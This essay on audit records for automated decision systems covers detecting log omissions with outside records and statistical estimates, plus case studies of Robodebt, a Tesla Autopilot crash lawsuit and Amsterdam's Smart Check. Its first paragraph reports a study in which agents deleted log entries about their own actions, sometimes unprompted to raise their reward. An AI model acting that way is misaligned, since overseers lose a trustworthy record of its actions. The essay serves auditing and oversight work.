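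Entries can go missing without bad intent. Some systems keep running when their logging fails, and *No Decision Without a Record* warns that completeness is hardest to maintain when a system is under stress. The chain could instead block every decision until its record is safely stored, but then a logging fault would stop recruitment. Agents can also delete entries about their own actions. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, cites a study in which agents did this when asked to, and sometimes without being asked when it increased their reward.

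An auditor can detect an omission from an agent's log only by comparing the log with a record that the agent does not write. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives the example of an invented firm that says a person approves every email its agent sends outside the company. The agent keeps a log, an authorisation server records approvals, and a mail gateway records every external delivery. All three records agree for one email, but for another, the agent logged a confirmation in its chat window and the gateway recorded the delivery, while the server had no approval. If the server's log is complete, this second email disproves the firm's claim. To support the claim, an auditor would have to match every delivery to an approval.

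The gateway's log would also show any email that the agent left out of its own log. But the same firm holds all three records, so a dishonest manager could alter them together. An outsider is better protected if another organisation holds a comparable record, or a dated hash of the log, which would reveal later changes and deletions. Suppose an independent jobs website forwarded 1,000 applications to the supermarket chain, but the chain's log contains only 988. The website can identify the missing 12, and the auditor can ask the chain about them.

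The outside record has to cover the right events. *HANSARD* (2026), a proposed design for investigating teams of agents, places separate recorders at five points, including every use of a tool and every message between agents. The recorders number the events, so a lost entry leaves a gap in the numbering. This works only for the channels they monitor. The jobs website, for example, would have no record of applications that arrived by email.

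If nobody has a complete record, an auditor may be able to estimate how much is missing by comparing incomplete ones. Suppose one log contains 80 actions, another contains 60, and 48 appear in both. The second log therefore contains 60% of the actions in the first. If it also contains 60% of all actions, there were about 100 in total. The two logs together contain 92 different actions, so about eight are in neither.

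Theodoro tested a more elaborate version by replaying recorded agent sessions while shutting down and restarting the programs that passed on the logs. The estimated range contained the true number of actions in 269 of 277 runs. Theodoro excluded another 23 runs because of data problems, and counting those as failures lowers the success rate from 97% to 90%. The method relied on a record of the system's final state, such as which files had changed. Without that record, the range contained the true number in only 10 of the 277 runs.

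The estimate can fail without warning if the logs tend to miss the same actions. In one simulation, Theodoro made the logs lose a fifth more of the actions that left no trace in the final state, and the range contained the true number only 18.7% of the time. Even with a correct estimate, the auditor would know only roughly how many actions are missing (about eight, say), not whether any of them involved the applicant in forty-eighth place.

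## Three cases in which records mattered

Besides being incomplete, a record can be missing because nobody made it or nobody kept it. It can be withheld, deliberately or by mistake, from a person who needs it. It can also reach someone who could act on it but ignores it. People harmed by a system often can't tell which of these has happened, because each leaves them without an explanation. Investigators eventually found out in three cases, one each from Australia, Florida and Amsterdam.

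### Robodebt

Robodebt was a scheme to recover supposed overpayments from Australians who had received welfare benefits. According to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a later public inquiry, the Department of Human Services developed the scheme, which began in 2015 and reached back to the 2010–11 financial year. It applied simple rules and used no machine learning, so nobody could blame its errors on an opaque model.

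The central rule was income averaging. Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the department had tax data covering a whole year. Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 between July and December, lost her job and lived on benefits until June. Averaging spreads her earnings over all 26 fortnights, so she appears to have earned A$1,000 in each fortnight for which she reported earning nothing. Under the scheme, the department could then demand that she repay benefits she had been entitled to.

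The question was whether the department could lawfully raise debts from such averages without other evidence. According to the legal magazine LSJ, an internal minute from June 2014 set out the scheme's essential features and did not identify legislation as an obstacle. In October, Human Services described the idea to the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for social security policy, but intended to develop the proposal alone. Social Services asked for legal advice anyway, and in November it learned that averaging "did not accord with legislation".

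The Royal Commission found no evidence that Social Services passed this advice to Human Services at the time. Human Services sought legal advice three times in 2015 but never explicitly asked whether averaging was lawful, the broadcaster SBS reported from the hearings. One witness, Mr Brown, had thought a further opinion from the government's solicitor unnecessary because, he said, the internal advice was so decisive that it should have ended the proposal immediately. He may have been right about the advice, but the department developing the proposal had apparently not seen it.

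Mark Gladman, a former deputy general counsel at Human Services, told the inquiry that he had raised concerns within the department in 2017. InDaily's *Govt robodebt legal advice ‘lame, unconvincing’* (2023) reports that senior public servants said they had questioned the scheme's legality but no action followed. According to Neilson (2023), in *‘Compromised’ in-house lawyers condemned in robodebt report*, the legal team at Social Services asked in September 2017 for advice that would justify averaging, while others were questioning whether it was lawful. Advice obtained this way is a poor record of why the government adopted the rule two years earlier.

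The government also kept losing individual cases. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* describes numerous tribunal decisions that ruled against averaging while the scheme continued until 2019. A person who won her case had her debt reconsidered, but the government kept applying averaging to everyone else.

The Federal Court eventually found the scheme unlawful. *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, APRA, reports that in 2020 the government settled a class action and reduced to zero every debt it had raised wholly or partly through averaging, and that the prime minister apologised. The Royal Commission heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

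The Commission published its report in July 2023. In the preface, reproduced in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), Commissioner Catherine Holmes criticises the scheme's rushed introduction and the lack of interest in whether it was legal. She also describes "dishonesty and collusion" to hide its lack of a legal basis. The Australian Government accepted all 56 of her recommendations, some only in principle.

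### Benavides v. Tesla

Autopilot is Tesla's set of driver-assistance features. On the 2019 Model S, it adjusted the car's speed to traffic and steered it within its lane, but the driver had to watch the road and stay ready to take over.

The lawsuit was largely about two of Tesla's design choices. According to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025), the plaintiffs argued that Tesla should have restricted Autopilot to the roads it was designed for and done more to make sure drivers paid attention. The owner's manual said that the steering feature was only for highways and limited-access roads, but the software let drivers turn it on elsewhere.

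On 25 April 2019, George McGee was using Autopilot on a two-lane rural road in Key Largo, Florida. He had pressed the accelerator and was travelling at 62 mph when he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran through a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The impact pushed the Tahoe into 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, killing her and severely injuring him.

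The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) lists what the car had detected: a stop sign, the stop line, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe. The car gave no audible warning of these and did not brake. About 1.65 seconds before the collision, or about 46 metres at 62 mph, Autopilot switched itself off with a visual alert but no stated cause. The two sides disagreed about whether McGee had disabled the emergency brakes by pressing the accelerator, so a detailed account of what the sensors detected did not settle why the car failed to stop.

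Tesla also had a record of how McGee drove. In the three months he owned the car, he had 23 "strikeouts", in which the car suspended Autopilot because he was not paying attention. He would often pull over, shift into park and back into drive, and carry on with Autopilot. On his last drive, he already had one strikeout and was one warning chime away from another. According to the court's order, Tesla had recorded this misuse but did not give him more training or significantly restrict his use of the feature.

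McGee's own responsibility was never much in doubt. He told the emergency operator that he had been looking down, and later accepted that it was his job to watch for stop signs.

The plaintiffs struggled to get the data from the moments before the crash. Electrek (2025), citing the trial transcripts, reported that the car had uploaded a "collision snapshot" to Tesla's server within about three minutes of the collision. According to The Spokesman-Review, Tesla told the plaintiffs it did not have the data. The plaintiffs recovered a chip from the wrecked car and turned to a hacker known as greentheonly, who specialised in damaged Teslas.

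The hacker worked in a Starbucks near Miami airport, using a forensic copy of the Autopilot unit's contents. FlowingData's *Hacker accesses crash data against Tesla in $243m ruling*, quoting the Washington Post's account, says he found key data marked for deletion within minutes, along with confirmation that Tesla had received the snapshot. Tesla later said in court that the data had been on its servers all along.

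This shows that Tesla had the data when it said it did not, but not that Tesla lied. The plaintiffs' lawyers said the company had hidden or lost key evidence. Tesla said it had honestly not thought the data was there (Michigan Public, 2025). Either way, the plaintiffs might not have had the data at trial without the chip.

In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible, according to CBT News' *Judge rejects Tesla’s appeal in $243 million Autopilot fatality case*. It awarded $243 million against the company, including $200 million in punitive damages. The Marquette analysis mentions suggestions that Tesla deleted crash data in its discussion of the punitive damages. The data dispute may have increased the award, but the verdict alone doesn't show by how much.

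Tesla (2025) asked for a new trial, arguing in part that the judge should not have admitted the evidence about its handling of the data. The judge refused in February 2026, finding that the trial evidence "more than supports" the verdict (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla then appealed. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* describes a July 2026 brief in which the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia ask the appeals court to throw out the judgment or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages. That limit would be about $127 million, based on the $42.3 million in compensatory damages that Tesla gives in its motion. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group that also supports Tesla, lists the appeal as pending on its case page, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026).

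### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Smart Check was a machine-learning model that Amsterdam built to pick out welfare applications for investigation, a task that caseworkers do by hand. The city trained it on 3,400 past investigations. It calculated a risk score from 15 characteristics, such as an applicant's assets and past benefits, and flagged anyone who scored above 0.56. A flag led to an investigation, not an automatic rejection. Investigators can demand bank records and visit people's homes, and an applicant may have to wait longer for money.

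The city had to decide whether to try the model on real applicants and, after the trial, whether to continue. Its records included impact assessments on data protection and human rights, several versions of the model and the results of its bias tests. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the technical account of a journalistic investigation published in 2025, uses these records to show how much depended on the definition of fairness. The table gives the account's figures for the city's first model.

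| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged for investigation | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model looks biased against non-Dutch applicants on the first three measures and against Dutch applicants on the last. The city chose to equalise the share of all applicants wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It rejected the last measure as too narrowly focused on the efficiency of the model's predictions. An outsider can therefore see what the city chose, an alternative it rejected and why, which is more than most of the published documents discussed earlier offer.

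The city also tested its caseworkers, which organisations rarely do before introducing an algorithm. The caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. This baseline let the city compare the model with the existing process, as well as ask whether the model was fair.

The Participation Council, a committee that included benefit recipients and their advocates, also objected in writing. It had persuaded the city to use fewer characteristics and leave out age, but in March 2022 it asked the city to stop the experiment altogether, arguing that the algorithm was "disproportionate" when only around 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city went ahead. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), which reproduces MIT Technology Review's story from the joint investigation, quotes the project manager as saying there was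 "too much emotion" in the group.

To correct the bias against non-Western nationals, the data scientists changed how much weight the model gave to different past cases. In tests, the gap in wrongful flags almost disappeared. In 2023, they then piloted the model on nearly 1,600 real applications to test whether it was unbiased and better than caseworkers at detecting problem applications.

The model failed on both counts. It sent more people for investigation than before and was hardly more likely to pick the right ones. It was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals than others. The extra flags probably arose partly because more than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people. Lighthouse thinks the city could have fixed this by raising the threshold, but finds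 the new bias harder to explain.

Amsterdam let journalists see an unusual amount of this. Lighthouse Reports had spent more than a year fighting for similar material elsewhere, but Amsterdam answered its records request immediately. Data protection law prevented the city from sharing individual applicants' data, so the journalists sent their tests to city staff, who ran them and returned the totals. In *The Limits of Ethical AI*, Lighthouse describes this arrangement as, to its knowledge, a first. The city could have returned false figures, but Lighthouse saw no sign that it had. City council members, by contrast, learned of the pilot only in the month it was due to launch.

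In November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot. He later told the council that he would have found it very hard to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias". The bias tests and the comparison with caseworkers supported that decision but did not require it. Staff with the same results wanted perhaps 12 more months to improve the model, and Lighthouse mentions growing political pressure. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on consultants.

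Even these records had faults. When the city repeated parts of its analysis for Lighthouse, it could not reproduce its original division of the data into training and test sets, and some figures differed from those in its bias report. The city also had not checked whether the model treated parents differently. Lighthouse did, and found that the model was more likely to wrongly flag applicants with children.

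The public register is also misleading about how the project ended. City of Amsterdam's *Researchworthiness*, an automatic English translation of the register entry, lists the system as "out of use" but still says that the model treats almost all groups more equally than the existing process and selects applications better than staff can. The entry was last changed in September 2025, nearly two years after the pilot had contradicted both statements. Another city considering a similar model would get a better impression of Smart Check from the register than from the pilot.

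### Which records failed, and how

Each case involved more than one kind of failure, though one did most of the damage in Australia and another in Florida.

| Case | Missing | Withheld | Ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | An explicit question from Human Services about whether averaging was lawful | The 2014 legal advice, which Social Services did not pass on | Later internal warnings and tribunal decisions |
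| Benavides v. Tesla | The cause of Autopilot switching itself off | The collision snapshot | McGee's 23 strikeouts |
| Smart Check | A bias test for parents, and the original division of the data | No important record from the journalists, apart from personal data | The finding that caseworkers were biased too |

Robodebt was mainly a failure to act on warnings. Before the scheme began, Social Services had advice that should have stopped it. Social Services knew what the advice said throughout, but kept it from the department that needed it most. In the Tesla case, the plaintiffs' main difficulty was a withheld record. The strikeouts are a less clear example of an ignored record, because the court's order does not establish that anyone at Tesla looked at them before the crash.

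In the Smart Check case, records mostly worked, but only for the algorithm. After the pilot, the city returned to caseworkers whose bias it had measured. It promised a report on human bias in the welfare process, then postponed it several times. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the project, found this hard to accept because returning to the old process was also a decision.

### What a template could have changed

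A template helps most when the problem is a missing record. In 2014, a form could have required Human Services to state which legal provision allowed it to calculate debts from averages, who had advised on this and where the advice was. Brandes's list includes a similar question about the governing rule. Staff would have had to request an opinion or leave the answer conspicuously blank, and a copy sent to Social Services for approval would have reached people who knew the answer.

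A template might have prevented Robodebt but would have been unlikely to end it. Rejecting income averaging in 2014 would have meant giving up a savings proposal, but by 2017 it would have meant admitting that the government had raised debts unlawfully for two years. Officials who colluded to conceal the problem could also have entered false information in the template.

In the Tesla case, the car had already recorded the data the plaintiffs needed, so another log would have been of little use. An index might have helped. If a manufacturer must list every kind of data a car records, where each copy goes and how long the company keeps it, a plaintiff can ask for the collision snapshot by name. The company's own staff would also know where to look, which would have prevented the kind of honest mistake that Tesla described. An index does much less against a company that is determined to conceal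 something. Overcoming that takes a court that can penalise non-disclosure, as under the EU's new product liability rules, or a copy held by someone else.

The strikeouts raise the question of which event should reopen a decision, a question that none of the three toolkits examined earlier covers directly. Tesla could, for example, have set a rule that five strikeouts in a month would trigger a review of the driver's access to Autopilot. McGee averaged nearly eight a month. Somebody would still have needed authority to restrict a paying customer's car, and the rule might not have prevented this crash, since drivers also look at their phones without Autopilot.

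Amsterdam had already done most of what toolkits recommend, so a better template could have made only modest improvements. It might have prompted the team to test for bias against parents, preserve the exact data split and update the register after the pilot. It could not have settled whether the city should score welfare applicants at all, which was the Participation Council's objection. Elisabeth IJmker, a city councillor, said such questions are "something you cannot put into a checkbox". A form can still require elected representatives to answer them before the work starts, and record their decision. Amsterdam's representatives first heard about the project after the city had worked on it for years.

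### Why these cases cannot establish a rate

All three cases are known in detail because records became available, each time under unusual circumstances. A royal commission with power to compel evidence investigated Robodebt. The Florida plaintiffs had a surviving chip and someone who could read it. Amsterdam opened its files when, according to Lighthouse, it was confident it had built a fair system.

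When good records make harm easier to uncover, the known cases can be badly unrepresentative. Suppose 100 AI systems have harmed people, and the organisations behind 50 of them kept good records. If outsiders uncover 20 of the well-documented cases but only two of the others, then 20 of the 22 known cases (91%) will involve good records, compared with half of all cases. Anyone who studied only the known cases would conclude that organisations nearly always document their systems and that the real problem is getting them to disclose or use their records. Missing records would seem rare because most of the cases without good records were never uncovered.

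Successes can also go unreported. If an engineer reads a test report and fixes a hiring tool before its release, no applicant complains and no journalist writes about it. The three cases may therefore understate how often people act on records. Smart Check is a partial exception, but journalists covered it because the city had tried so hard and still failed.

Three cases would be too few even without this bias. If researchers picked three harmful systems at random and found a withheld record in one, the true share could be from about 1% to 91% (the 95% confidence interval). A useful estimate would need a much larger sample, which researchers would have to choose before they knew which systems had caused harm or how good the records were. They would then ask every organisation for the same documents and record each refusal as a finding, because leaving out those that refused would bring back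 the bias.
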